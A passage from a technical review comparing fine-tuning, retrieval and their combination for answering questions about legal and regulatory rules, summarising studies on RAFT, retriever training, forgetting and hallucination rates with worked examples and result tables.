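pₜ and pₛ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each possible token v, and N is the length of the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the student one "right" token at each position. Here the student learns the probabilities of all the alternatives, so it also learns which answers to avoid. If the document makes no difference to a word, teacher and student already agree and the student has little to change.

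The team tested this on four collections of about 200 documents each, drawn from Wikipedia, news articles, Reddit posts and product reviews. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without access to the documents when answering, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 80.7% and prompt distillation 88.4%. The untrained model with retrieval averaged 89.2%. Training on more questions raised the distilled model's score to just over 90%, slightly ahead of retrieval.

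In *SPA* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues kept the ordinary loss but used far more text. They had a language model rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages in seven ways, including as case studies, discussions and a teacher's explanation, and trained on the results. The trained model answered 91.3% of questions without the passages, against 91.4% for the original model with the passages in front of it. But the training text was 120 million tokens long, about 4,000 times the length of the passages. At that ratio, a rulebook of one million tokens would need four billion tokens of training text.

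Longer documents were harder to learn. On passages of about 5,000 tokens, Tang and colleagues' model reached only 57%, up from 39% before training. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) reports a similar gap. Its trained model, which devised its own ways to study the text, scored 66% on short factual questions from Wikipedia but 26% on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. Regulations are probably more like the filings, but none of these studies tested how well models retain legal text.

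Training can also damage what the model already knew, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *MixSD* (2026) taught invented facts to a 1.7-billion-weight model, which then recalled 99% of them. When the facts were in the prompt, the model had answered every question correctly before training but answered only 9% correctly afterwards, so it had become almost useless as the generator in a RAG system. The paper's remedy is to train on text the model is already likely to produce, made by mixing tokens it generates with and without the fact in the prompt. With the best settings, an 8-billion-weight model learned 97% of the facts and kept its average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The smallest model still lost more than a quarter of its score.

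### Reciting a rule and applying it

Remembering a provision is only part of answering a question about it. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) contains 3,165 items that ask for the exact wording of a numbered article. A worker who is owed money would describe his situation rather than ask for Article 16 of the law on labour disputes. The model would then have to recognise which article covered his situation, check the conditions and reach a conclusion. *GPBam* (2026), a German test, measures recall and application separately by asking models to recite provisions and to write full legal opinions on the facts of a case.

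Training can improve one of these abilities and harm the other. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) compared several methods on legal tasks, with these scores for one model:

| Method | Reciting articles | Answering knowledge questions | Finding the article that fits the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.3 | 37.2 | 79.0 |
| Continued training on text | 48.1 | 31.4 | 59.4 |
| LoRA | 42.2 | 38.4 | 8.6 |
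| Retrieval | 27.5 | 92.0 | 83.2 |
| Added memory model | 24.9 | 72.8 | 80.6 |

Continued training doubled the recitation score, but the model became worse at answering questions and at matching articles to facts. The memory model in the last row is a separately trained network with 1.7 billion weights, attached to the original. It did not improve recitation but nearly doubled the score on knowledge questions. This is some of the best evidence that trained weights can hold usable legal knowledge, though retrieval still did much better on those questions. However, retrieval lowered the score from 79.9 to 57.2 when the task was to predict a prison term with the relevant article supplied.

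In a simpler test of the difference between recall and use, Wu and colleagues found that models that had learned two invented people's weights were no better than before at saying who was heavier. Tang and colleagues had more success with questions that drew on several news articles, where training raised closed-book accuracy from 61% to 87%. This may be because their training text included implications and worked cases as well as the facts.

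Li and colleagues train recall and application as separate skills. In the final stage, the model first practises completing the text of provisions, then listing every provision that applies to a set of facts, and only later predicting judgments. This stage raised the largest model's bar exam score from 56.4 to 62.4. That model scored 62.7 on LexEval's memory tasks, slightly above GPT-5's 62.3.

Training can also make a good general model worse. Mahadi and colleagues wrote 150 new questions, each tied to a known provision, and counted an answer as correct only if the model still chose it when the options were reordered. Without the law in the prompt, training raised the scores of the two weakest models by 13 and 16 points but lowered the score of the strongest, Qwen3.5-4B, from 77% to 69%. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored 94% when the prompt included the relevant provision and four others from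 the same act. The training examples also included the relevant provision, so they gave the models more practice in reading law than in remembering it.

### Guesses and repealed rules

Fine-tuning may also make a model more likely to guess. If an example contains a fact the model hasn't learned, the loss still falls when the model gives the answer a high probability. Over many such examples, the model may learn to give specific, confident answers to questions of this type, whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. Unless developers include refusals among the examples, the training doesn't teach the model to recognize questions it can't answer.

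The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who changed the dates in their news questions to future dates. The OpenAI models should have refused to answer, but they refused at most 10% of the time. When asked about the temperature at a game in 2030, they still gave the figure for 2024. The altered questions were almost identical to the training questions, so the models may have been matching familiar wording rather than showing a general tendency to guess. Either way, the effect would be harmful in law, because changing only the year in a question can change which rule applies.

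Some legal training could make the problem worse. Li and colleagues gave a larger model access to a database of statutes and precedents so that it would produce reliable training examples. They then had a model remove phrases such as "according to the reference materials" from the answers, so that the law appeared to come from memory. They argue that this reduces invented citations, because the trained model will not have those materials when it answers. But it also trains the model to state from memory rules that the larger model had to look up.

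Repealed rules are also hard to remove from a trained model. Training spreads each rule over many weights, so there is no single entry to delete, and training on paraphrases of the rule links it to many different questions. Developers can train the model on the new answer, but it may still give the old one when a question looks different from those in the new training data.

Wu and colleagues' medical test shows how this happens. GPT-4o learned that the recommended age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75 for adults with no other conditions. It gave the new age when asked directly, but when asked about a healthy woman of 72, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60. Similarly, a model that correctly states a new benefits rule when asked directly could still apply the repealed one when a claimant describes her circumstances.

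Some methods edit individual facts in a model's weights, but the *MixSD* paper cites evidence that many such edits gradually damage the rest of the model.

### Stable rules, narrow collections and cheap retraining

Supporters of fine-tuning can reply that many rules rarely change. The six acts in Mahadi and colleagues' study date from 1860 to 1908, and a model can learn the basic concepts of contract or evidence without frequent updates. This argument is good for teaching legal reasoning but weaker for benefit rates and tax thresholds, which often change every year. Even an old act can contain a recent amendment, which the model would have to distinguish from the older text.

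Supporters of fine-tuning can also point out that an institution may need only a small collection. The São Paulo system has 866 documents, which is much closer to the 200 that Kujanpää and colleagues used than to the whole of GOV.UK. A training run of a day or two might be acceptable for a university that changes its regulations once a term. Kujanpää and colleagues generated 30 training questions for every test question, then trained their 8-billion-weight model for 24 hours on one GPU.

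Because retraining is cheap, developers can also deal with repealed rules, at least partly, by discarding last term's adapter and training a new one from the original model using only the current rules. This removes whatever the old adapter had learned, but not repealed rules that the original model learned from the web. The original model is likely to have learned such rules from national legislation, but less likely to have learned them from one university's regulations. Developers could also keep the old adapters and use each for questions about its own period, if the system could tell which date mattered.

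Testing each new adapter may cost more than the computing needed to train it. An adapter can affect answers about rules that have not changed, so staff would have to retest the whole collection, not only the amended provisions. They would also need to check general questions. In Kujanpää and colleagues' study, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's average on six university-level subjects from 38.3% to 31.9%, although the training documents were unrelated to those subjects. Prompt distillation limited the fall to 34.0%, and mixing in general examples during training brought the score back to 37.2%.

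## The case for combining retrieval with training

A system can take its facts from documents and still use training to get better at finding and reading them. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) compare using a fine-tuned model without documents to studying for a closed-book exam, and using a general model with retrieval to taking an open-book exam without studying. They recommend training the model to answer from retrieved documents, which is like studying for an open-book exam.

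*Enhancing Admission Inquiry Responses with Fine-Tuned Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Virabyan, 2026) is one of the few direct comparisons of retrieval and fine-tuning on official rules. It studies enquiries to the admissions office of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, which can receive more than 2,000 a day. Virabyan trained a model with nine billion weights on about 8,000 question-answer pairs, which another model had written from the admissions rules and web pages, and then compared four set-ups on 210 past enquiries.

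| Set-up | Facts recalled (%) | Exact data, such as dates and links (%) | Staff rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, closed-book | 22.3 | 25.6 | 3.2 |
| Retrieval only | 75.1 | 91.4 | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 72.7 | 48.3 | 7.9 |
| Both | 92.7 | 88.3 | 8.9 |

Combining retrieval with fine-tuning recalled the most facts and pleased the staff most, but it scored three points lower than retrieval alone on exact data. Such errors matter because an applicant given the wrong deadline can lose a place. The difference may be due to chance, and members of the project team marked the answers. However, other research has found a way that fine-tuning could cause such a decline.

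### How fine-tuning can weaken reading

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) gave models text that contradicted what the models had learned in their original training. In one test, a passage suggested that the capital of France was Lyon. A model that answered "Lyon" instead of "Paris" was relying on the passage rather than on its original training.

They repeated such tests while fine-tuning the models on general instructions and answers. One version of Llama 2 followed the text about 30% of the time before this training and 60% early in it, but only about 35% as training continued. They call this rise and fall context-parametric inversion ("parametric" refers to knowledge in the weights). Scores on standard benchmarks kept rising long after the fall began, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed it.

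The cause is training examples that the model could answer without the text. In the usual loss, the push from one token of an example answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose that early in training p is 0.1 for examples that need the text and 0.7 for those that do not. The push from the examples that need the text is three times as strong (0.9 against 0.3), so the model learns to use the text. Later, p might be 0.95 for those examples and 0.8 for the others. The push from the examples that do not need the text is now four times as strong (0.2 against 0.05). The model can do better on them by using its memory, so training moves it back towards relying on memory.

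Including a passage with every example does not prevent this. Goyal and colleagues saw the same fall when they trained on SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage always contains the answer word for word. The fall almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of the examples that the model could most easily predict without the passage. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also reports that supervised fine-tuning can reduce a model's ability to use text that the user supplies.

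This matters for law because a retrieved provision often contradicts an older rule that the model learned in training. A model trained on many web pages about section 71 needs to follow section 71ZB when the retriever supplies it. Training it on questions about famous, stable provisions could make it less likely to do so, because it can answer those questions without using the retrieved text.

### Practice with passages

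Developers can reduce the problem by training the generator on examples that contain useful passages. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three models, one on examples with supporting text and one on examples without it. The versions trained with text scored 5.5 percentage points higher on average when the test questions came with relevant text, but lower when the questions came with no text. These results do not conflict with those of Goyal and colleagues, who compared a model with its own earlier peak rather than comparing two finished models.

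Lee and colleagues suggest keeping both versions of the model and choosing between them based on whether the question comes with text. An office that answers legal questions has less use for the version that answers without text, since the office would usually prefer the system to refuse when the search finds nothing.

Training with relevant passages has another drawback. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models on questions from four subjects, including law, with eight documents in every prompt. They varied how many of the eight came from the same subject as the question. Models trained with more same-subject documents did better when given documents that supported the right answer, but they were easier to mislead with documents that supported a wrong one and did worse with no documents.

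A benefits office would want a generator that relies on the retrieved text of section 71ZB over what it learned in training. But that generator would also be more likely to answer from section 71 if the retriever returned that instead, so search quality becomes more important as the generator gets better at using retrieved text.

### RAFT step by step

Zhang and colleagues introduced retrieval-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), a method for this kind of practice, and Deußer and colleagues adapted it to the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market. The ESA question illustrates below how the adapted version works.

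1. Take a question and the passage that answers it, such as section 71ZB.
2. Add distractors, which are passages that the search might return but that do not answer the question. Deußer and colleagues take them from their own retriever, so that the generator practises on the mistakes it will meet in use.
3. Leave the right passage out of some examples. In 70% of theirs, the prompt contains the right passage and three distractors. In the other 30%, it contains four distractors and nothing that answers the question. They shuffle the passages so that position gives no clue.
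4. Ask a stronger model to write the example answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gives its reasons and then its answer, uses only the supplied passages, and states when they do not settle the question.
5. Fine-tune the generator on the results.

The loss is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the input also includes the passages. Only the tokens of the reasons and the answer count towards the loss, so the model does not learn to reproduce the passages.

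When Zhang and colleagues leave the right passage out of a training example, they keep the correct answer, which they say compels the model to memorise it. Deußer and colleagues leave the passage out to teach the model to refuse. Their approach suits legal questions better, because a model that practises giving correct answers without support may also give incorrect ones without support. Zhang and colleagues got their best results with the right passage in 40%, 60% or all of the examples, depending on the test.

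In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested RAFT on a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, using medical questions, general knowledge and documentation for programmers. Adding retrieved documents to an ordinarily fine-tuned model lowered its score on four of the five test sets. On documentation for TensorFlow, a programming library, the score fell from 86.6 to 60.3. The RAFT model scored 86.9 with documents, so its advantage there was mainly that it avoided the loss caused by retrieval. RAFT helped much more on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It scored 35.3, while the ordinarily fine-tuned model scored 6.4 without documents and 4.4 with them. Some of RAFT's improvement over the model without fine-tuning came from answering in the expected style.

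### RAFT on financial rulebooks

Deußer and colleagues trained small adapters on only 150 to 200 examples, less than 1% of the available questions. They tested the generators on 150 questions, each with passages from the same retriever. The table shows RePASs, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when the passages support an answer and do not contradict it, and when the answer omits few of the obligations in the passages.

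| Generator | Untrained | Untrained, with three worked examples in the prompt | After RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.668 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.673 | 0.662 | 0.713 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.666 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.659 | 0.666 | Training failed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.735 | 0.702 | Training failed |

RAFT improved all three models that the researchers could train, and the smallest improved most. Each model's answers covered more of the obligations in the passages and contradicted the passages less. Gemma-2-2B's coverage rose from 17% to 28%, which is still low for a compliance team that needs every obligation.

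For Qwen, however, three worked examples in the prompt matched RAFT's score without any training. The same examples made Teuken and Gemma-2 worse, apparently because these models copied the examples' short form and left out obligations. An institution should therefore test worked examples on its own model before training it.

Training failed for the other two generators, for different reasons. Gemma-3's loss barely moved, which suggested it had little to learn from the examples. DeepSeek's model wrote inconsistent answers after the team merged the adapter into its weights. Without training, DeepSeek's model had the highest score in the study. It covered 88% of the obligations, but no single passage supported much of what it wrote.

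These results do not prove that RAFT makes answers better grounded, because models that received no passages scored almost as well on RePASs as untrained models with retrieval. Deußer and colleagues claim only that RAFT produces better answers of the kind found in the training examples.

The adapters mostly failed to transfer to questions about Australian case law. Qwen's score fell from 0.642 without the adapter to 0.581 with it, and Gemma-2's fell from 0.477 to 0.453. Only Teuken improved, from 0.559 to 0.586. Gemma-2 had learned to write short answers in the style of a rulebook, and these covered only 1% of the obligations in the long extracts from judgments. Deußer and colleagues conclude that a firm should expect to prepare new RAFT examples for each regulatory regime. But their test changed both the country and the type of document, so an adapter might transfer better between two similar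 rulebooks.

### A test that RAFT lost

Ordinary fine-tuning followed by retrieval can also work better than RAFT. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) trained Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, on 3,577 questions from the question banks of an American exam for nuclear reactor operators. The exam covers engineering fundamentals rather than regulations. They gave the models passages from official handbooks, which they tried splitting in two ways.

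| Training | No retrieval (%) | Fixed-length chunks (%) | Chunks that follow the headings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 62.3 | 64.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.6 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| RAFT | Not applicable | 77.5 | 75.5 |

RAFT trailed ordinary fine-tuning by about two points with either method of splitting. Hwang and colleagues suspect a flaw in their training data. The stronger model wrote its explanations after seeing passages from one retriever, but the RAFT examples contained passages from another. Some explanations could therefore state facts missing from the accompanying passages, which would teach the generator to go beyond its sources. Hwang and colleagues did not test whether this caused the difference, which is small enough to be chance. Deußer and colleagues avoided the problem by instructing their stronger model to use only the supplied passages.

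The table also shows that the benefits of training and retrieval overlap. With fixed-length chunks, training alone added 23.7 points and retrieval alone added 10.3. Together they added 27.8 rather than 34.0, because training had already taught the model some of what the handbooks contained. Splitting the text by headings worked better for the untrained model, but fixed-length chunks worked better after training, so a team that trains its generator should test its search settings again.

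### Training the retriever

Other supporters of the combination would train the embedding model, which is usually much smaller than the generator and so costs less to train. It also learns to match questions with passages and does not have to memorize the rules.

The usual method is contrastive training. Developers collect questions with their right passages and process them in batches. For each question, the model must give its own passage a higher similarity score than the passages belonging to the other questions in the batch:

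L = −log [exp(s(q, p⁺) ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(q, pⱼ) ÷ τ)]

Here, s is the similarity of two embeddings, p⁺ is the right passage, and the sum runs over every passage in the batch, including p⁺. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in similarity.

Suppose a batch contains just section 71ZB, which is the right section for the ESA question, and section 71, which is similar but wrong, and τ is 0.05. An untrained model gives the question a similarity of 0.80 to section 71ZB and 0.84 to section 71, so the fraction in brackets is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. If training changes the similarities to 0.85 and 0.75, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

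A random batch seldom contains two provisions that are so alike, so developers can search for close but wrong passages, called hard negatives, and add them. Deußer and colleagues found that this made their retriever worse. A compliance question often has several right passages, so a passage that resembles the labelled one may also be right. They therefore used only the other passages in each batch as negatives.

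Before contrastive training, the researchers turned each question into a statement, hid about 80% of its words, and trained their model, LegalBERT, to restore them with the help of the right passage. LegalBERT had already learned legal vocabulary from a large collection of legal text, but that had not made it good at search. Its Recall@10, the share of right passages that appear in the first ten results, was only 0.256. Training it to restore hidden words raised this to 0.495, contrastive training then raised it to 0.732, and adding keyword scores raised it to 0.774.

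Keyword search alone scored 0.678, and the best general embedding model in the test, E5-large-v2, scored 0.758. The finished retriever, which combined the trained embedding model with keyword scores, beat both, but the trained model alone did not beat E5. The team did not report results for E5 combined with keyword scores, which might have done better than the finished retriever. Training did bring a model about a third of E5's size close to E5's score, which helps an institution that runs everything on its own machines.

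The test questions came from rulebooks that the team had kept out of the training questions, so the retriever had learned something more general than specific pairs of questions and passages. The same training method raised Recall@10 on Australian case law from 0.190 to 0.923. But that retriever was trained on Australian questions, whereas the generators that failed there used adapters from Abu Dhabi, so the study does not show that retrievers transfer better than generators.

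### An assistant for Uzbek law

Danielyan, Avetisyan and Davtyan (2026), in *Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning*, recommend training the retriever but not the generator. Their assistant answers questions about Uzbek law. One version runs in the cloud and uses Google's embedding model and generator. The other runs on the machines of clients whose documents must stay in-house, so it can use only models with downloadable weights.

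The best open embedding model put a correct passage among its first five results for 87.6% of 178 test questions, compared with 96.1% for Google's model. The team then trained the open model on about 10,000 machine-translated questions and answers from online communities and 7,000 pairs of questions and legal passages from conversations that users of the cloud version had rated positively. The translated data alone raised its accuracy to about 90%, and both sets together raised it to 91.6%. The model trained on both sets succeeded on seven more questions, which closed about half of the 15-question gap to Google's model.

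The team also tried to train a generator with QLoRA but abandoned the attempt. Each prompt contained 50 retrieved passages, or 55,000 to 90,000 tokens, which made every experiment slow and expensive. They did not leave the passages out because they feared that this would teach the model to answer legal questions without sources. They also argued that the investment would soon lose its value, because new general models keep getting better at Uzbek and amendments would make any law stored in the weights out of date.

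They abandoned their attempt to train a generator and report no score for one. They acknowledge that their experience does not show such training to be infeasible elsewhere. Their argument about outdated law also concerns training with a different aim from RAFT's. Deußer and colleagues use RAFT to teach a model to read provisions and decline to answer when the provisions are missing, and an amendment need not make those skills obsolete.

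Even after training, the open embedding model led to lower-scoring answers than Google's. Danielyan and colleagues ran the whole system on 504 questions and had an LLM judge score the answers from 0 to 1. When they replaced Google's embedding model with their trained one, the score fell from 0.803 to 0.724 with Gemma 4 31B, an open generator, and from 0.721 to 0.671 with Qwen3.6, the faster generator they chose for clients' machines. They did not run the whole system with the untrained open embedding model, so their results don't show how much the training improved the answers.

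### Which part to train

Both teams believe the facts should come from retrieved text, and both found that training an embedding model on questions from the domain improved the search. Both also added keyword matching and designed their systems partly for institutions that cannot send documents to an outside company. They disagree about whether the generator is worth training as well.

The length of the prompts explains part of the disagreement. Deußer and colleagues trained their generators on four passages at a time, while the Uzbek team would have needed 50. They also used weaker generators, which had more room to improve. A university with short regulations and a small model is closer to the situation of Deußer and colleagues, while a national legal service that must search many overlapping statutes is closer to the Uzbek team's.

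Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, support the case for prioritizing the retriever. They tested every combination of three embedding models and two generators on 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Average accuracy ranged from 74% to 94% across embedding models, but only from 81% to 82% across generators. However, both generators were leading models of similar ability, so their results were unlikely to differ much. The Uzbek tests covered a wider range of generators, whose scores with Google's embedding model ran from 0.593 to 0.850. Butler and Butler also work for the company that makes the winning embedding model, and they did not train any models for the comparison.

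The best evidence comparing the two kinds of training comes from general-knowledge questions. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) trained the embedding model, the generator or both, and counted answers that exactly matched the expected wording. The table gives averages over four systems.

| Part trained | HotpotQA (%) | Training hours | PopQA (%) | Training hours |
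|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.3 | 0 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Embedding model | 11.1 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 0.4 |
| Generator | 28.4 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 2.9 |
| Both, separately | 29.3 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 3.2 |

Training the generator produced larger gains than training the embedding model but took about seven times as long. Exact matching probably exaggerates the generator's advantage, because a generator also scores higher by learning the expected form of the answer. On PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects, training the embedding model added 8.5 points even after the team had trained the generator. PopQA's questions are closer to those facing an office whose rules rarely appear on the web.

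An institution can examine its wrong answers to see whether retrieval or generation is the weaker part. Training the generator to read better would not have helped where the governing provision was missing from the prompt. If the prompt included the provision and the answer still misstated it, the problem was not the search. Butler and Butler found that with their best embedding model, the generator caused a larger share of the remaining errors. An institution that improves its retriever may therefore need to improve the generator next, through RAFT or simply a newer model.

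## How often each method gives wrong or unsupported answers

The most direct test of the two methods on official rules is Pellegrini's *Studying RAG architectures and Fine-Tuned LLMs for The Energy Trading Regulations Domain*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano (2025–26) on energy trading in Italy. It aimed to build an assistant for employees of Edison, an Italian energy company. Pellegrini put 144 questions to five open models with 3 to 80 billion weights. Each model answered on its own, with retrieval, after fine-tuning, and with both methods.

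Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and reference answers from the regulations. Every model answered each question five times. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 as the passing score. The table gives the average scores.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Completeness | Citations | Style | Consistency across the five answers |
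|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.55 | 3.78 | 3.00 | 4.30 | 5.13 |
| Retrieval only | 3.99 | 3.55 | 3.78 | 4.76 | 7.97 |
| Fine-tuning only | 4.52 | 4.39 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.39 |
| Both | 4.87 | 4.41 | 3.54 | 6.09 | 5.16 |

No set-up got a passing score for accuracy. Fine-tuning scored half a point more than retrieval, but much of that lead comes from how the test scored refusals. Half of the questions came from documents that Pellegrini deliberately left out of the index. The retrieval prompt told the models to refuse if the passages did not contain the answer, so a refusal was the correct reply to these questions. But the judge compared every reply with a full reference answer and gave refusals very low marks.

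On the other half, whose sources were in the index, retrieval raised the untrained models' scores from 3.21 to 5.60 for accuracy and from 2.75 to 5.26 for citations. One question was what a 2024 EU regulation requires of "IIP platforms". Without retrieval, the models invented meanings for the abbreviation, such as "Integrated Investment Platforms", and linked it to unrelated laws. With retrieval, they correctly identified them as inside information platforms, which need authorisation from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators.

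For an office with a complete index, the comparison that matters most is on questions with a source, but Pellegrini gives no separate score for the fine-tuned models on those questions. The published averages allow a rough estimate. Half the test questions have a source and half do not, so the untrained models without retrieval must have scored about 3.9 on the questions without a source (2 × 3.55 − 3.21). If fine-tuning did not make them worse on those questions, the fine-tuned models scored at most about 5.15 on the questions with a source (2 × 4.52 − 3.89), which is below the 5.60 for retrieval.

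The accuracy marks for each model also suggest that the judge's treatment of refusals distorted the ranking.

| Model | Retrieval only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 80 billion weights | 3.88 | 5.24 | 5.23 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 3.99 | 4.59 | 4.76 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 3.97 | 5.31 | 5.76 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 4.31 | 3.73 | 4.34 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 3.33 | 3.29 | 3.65 |

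Fine-tuning beat retrieval only for the three larger models. With retrieval, the small Gemma model outscored a Qwen model 20 times its size. The larger models may have lost marks for refusing more often when they had no source. When Pellegrini had the judge re-mark the larger Gemma model's retrieval answers and give credit for correct refusals, the model's accuracy rose from 3.97 to 5.72.

### What the fine-tuned models had practised

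Pellegrini first trained the models on 13,000 questions and answers, mostly about general civil law, that a different model had written. The models' answers became incoherent, which he attributes to the training and test answers differing in style. He then switched to about 950 examples on energy law, all written by Gemini, and used 70% of them for training. These examples came from the same pool of documents as the test questions, including some missing from the retrieval index. For test questions whose source was missing, the fine-tuned models had therefore been trained on related material that the retrieval system could not search.

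It is unclear how much law the models learned from the training examples. The examples were meant to teach format and tone, and a filter removed those with poor style, structure or coverage. Style scores improved far more than any others, while citation scores rose only from 3.00 to 3.23. A model that had learned many of the rules should also have become better at citing them. Virabyan's fine-tuned model for admissions enquiries was similarly weak on exact details, despite a much larger training set.

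Part of the improvement came from shorter answers. The system cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and the 32-billion-weight Qwen model hit this limit in 526 of its 720 answers before fine-tuning and in none afterward. An office might get some of the same benefit by raising the limit or asking for shorter answers, though Pellegrini did not test either.

The thesis also reports "grounding" scores of 4.75 for fine-tuning and 2.92 for retrieval. The judge used this score to rate how well an answer applied the rules to Edison's business, so retrieval's lower score is not evidence that it produced more unsupported statements.

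### Answering without a source

Pellegrini counted how often two of the retrieval systems answered and how often they refused. Each system gave 360 replies to questions whose source was in the index and 360 to questions whose source was not.

| | Gemma, 27 billion weights | Llama, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Source in the index, answered | 293 | 320 |
| Source in the index, refused | 67 | 40 |
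| No source, answered | 77 | 228 |
| No source, refused | 283 | 132 |

Without a source, Gemma still answered in 77 of 360 cases (21%) and Llama in 228 (63%). Llama looks better on only the questions with a source, because it refused fewer of them. A developer who tested only questions that the index could answer might therefore choose the model that makes up more answers.

Pellegrini calls every answer without a source a hallucination. The index does not support these answers, but some may be correct, since a model can learn a rule during its original training. The counts also don't show how many of the sourced answers were correct.

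Many of the refusals in the second row were reasonable. The search could miss a source that was in the index, so the generator never received it. One question was about when a company must publish inside information at the weekend. The search returned passages about the general duty to publish but not the section with the relevant cases, so the generator refused, as instructed.

Llama, a small model, sometimes made mistakes when the passages it received were related to the question but did not answer it. When asked to define "nominations matching", a procedure at the points where gas networks connect, it combined the definition of a network operator with parts of an internal company policy and invented a technical procedure. When asked how to replace a faulty gas meter, it correctly answered that the passages did not cover the subject, but then added general guidelines from its training.

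Fine-tuning made this problem worse. Pellegrini gave the models that combined both methods the same instruction to refuse, but they tended to answer anyway, often from memory rather than from the passages. He does not report how many times this happened, but the consistency scores give an indirect indication, because a model that gives the same refusal five times is perfectly consistent, while five invented answers are likely to differ. The larger Gemma model's consistency score fell from 9.19 with retrieval alone to 6.26 with both methods.

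The training examples explain much of this. Nearly all of them paired a question with a full answer, so the models had little practice in refusing. They also contained no retrieved passages, the condition under which Goyal and colleagues' context-parametric inversion is most likely. The combination's accuracy of 4.87, the highest in the study, is hard to interpret because the judge gave marks for attempting questions that the system should have refused.

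Pellegrini recommends refusing to answer, before the generator runs, if no passage is similar enough to the question. That would help when the index has nothing on the subject, but not if the search for the ESA claimant returned section 71, which closely resembles the right provision. Deußer and colleagues' method trains the generator for that situation by including examples whose passages do not contain the answer.

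### Unsupported claims in retrieval systems

Retrieval systems also make unsupported statements when the index does contain the answer. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analysed eight systems that combined two retrievers (BM25 keyword search and the E5 embedding model) with four generators. The systems answered 149 English questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. The questions come from ClaimRAG-LAW, the benchmark in the same team's *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert checked them.

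Software splits each answer into claims, the smallest factual statements that can stand alone, and looks for each one in the reference answer and the retrieved passages. A claim found in neither is unsupported. Suppose an answer about new-style ESA claims that the department can recover an overpayment, that it must revise the award first, and that it must write off its own mistakes after a year. If only the last claim is unsupported, the answer's claim-level rate is one in three. A system's claim-level rate is the average of the rates for all its answers.

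The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, so this answer would count in full. The strict rates count only claims that contradict the text, so they would include the invented write-off if a passage ruled it out, but not if the passages did not mention it.

| System | GDPR: claims (%) | GDPR: answers (%) | GDPR: answers, strict (%) | Civil code: claims (%) | Civil code: answers (%) | Civil code: answers, strict (%) |
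|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 29.5 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 45.8 | 24.4 |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 16.4 | 41.1 | 27.9 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9 | 30.9 | 14.7 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 20.8 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 10.7 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 32.1 | 27.9 |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 4.7 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 11.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
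| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 22.0 | 20.8 |

Between 8% and 48% of answers contained an unsupported claim. Most of these contained only one, though the worst had nine.

A low claim-level rate can go with a high answer-level rate because long answers have more chances for an error. If each of *n* claims has the same independent chance *c* of being unsupported, an answer contains at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. On the GDPR, BM25 with GPT-5 made 17.9 claims per answer, and 1.5% of its claims were unsupported. The formula gives 24%, close to the measured 20.1%. E5 with Mixtral had three times the claim-level rate but made only six claims per answer, and its answer-level rate was almost the same. Shortening a system's answers could therefore lower its answer-level rate without making any single claim more reliable.

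These rates leave out claims that the passages support but that still do not match the reference answer. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, Das and colleagues sorted the claims as follows:

- 49.6% matched the reference answer;
- 47.5% did not, but came from a passage relevant to the question;
- 1.4% did not, and came from an irrelevant passage;
- 1.5% had no support anywhere.

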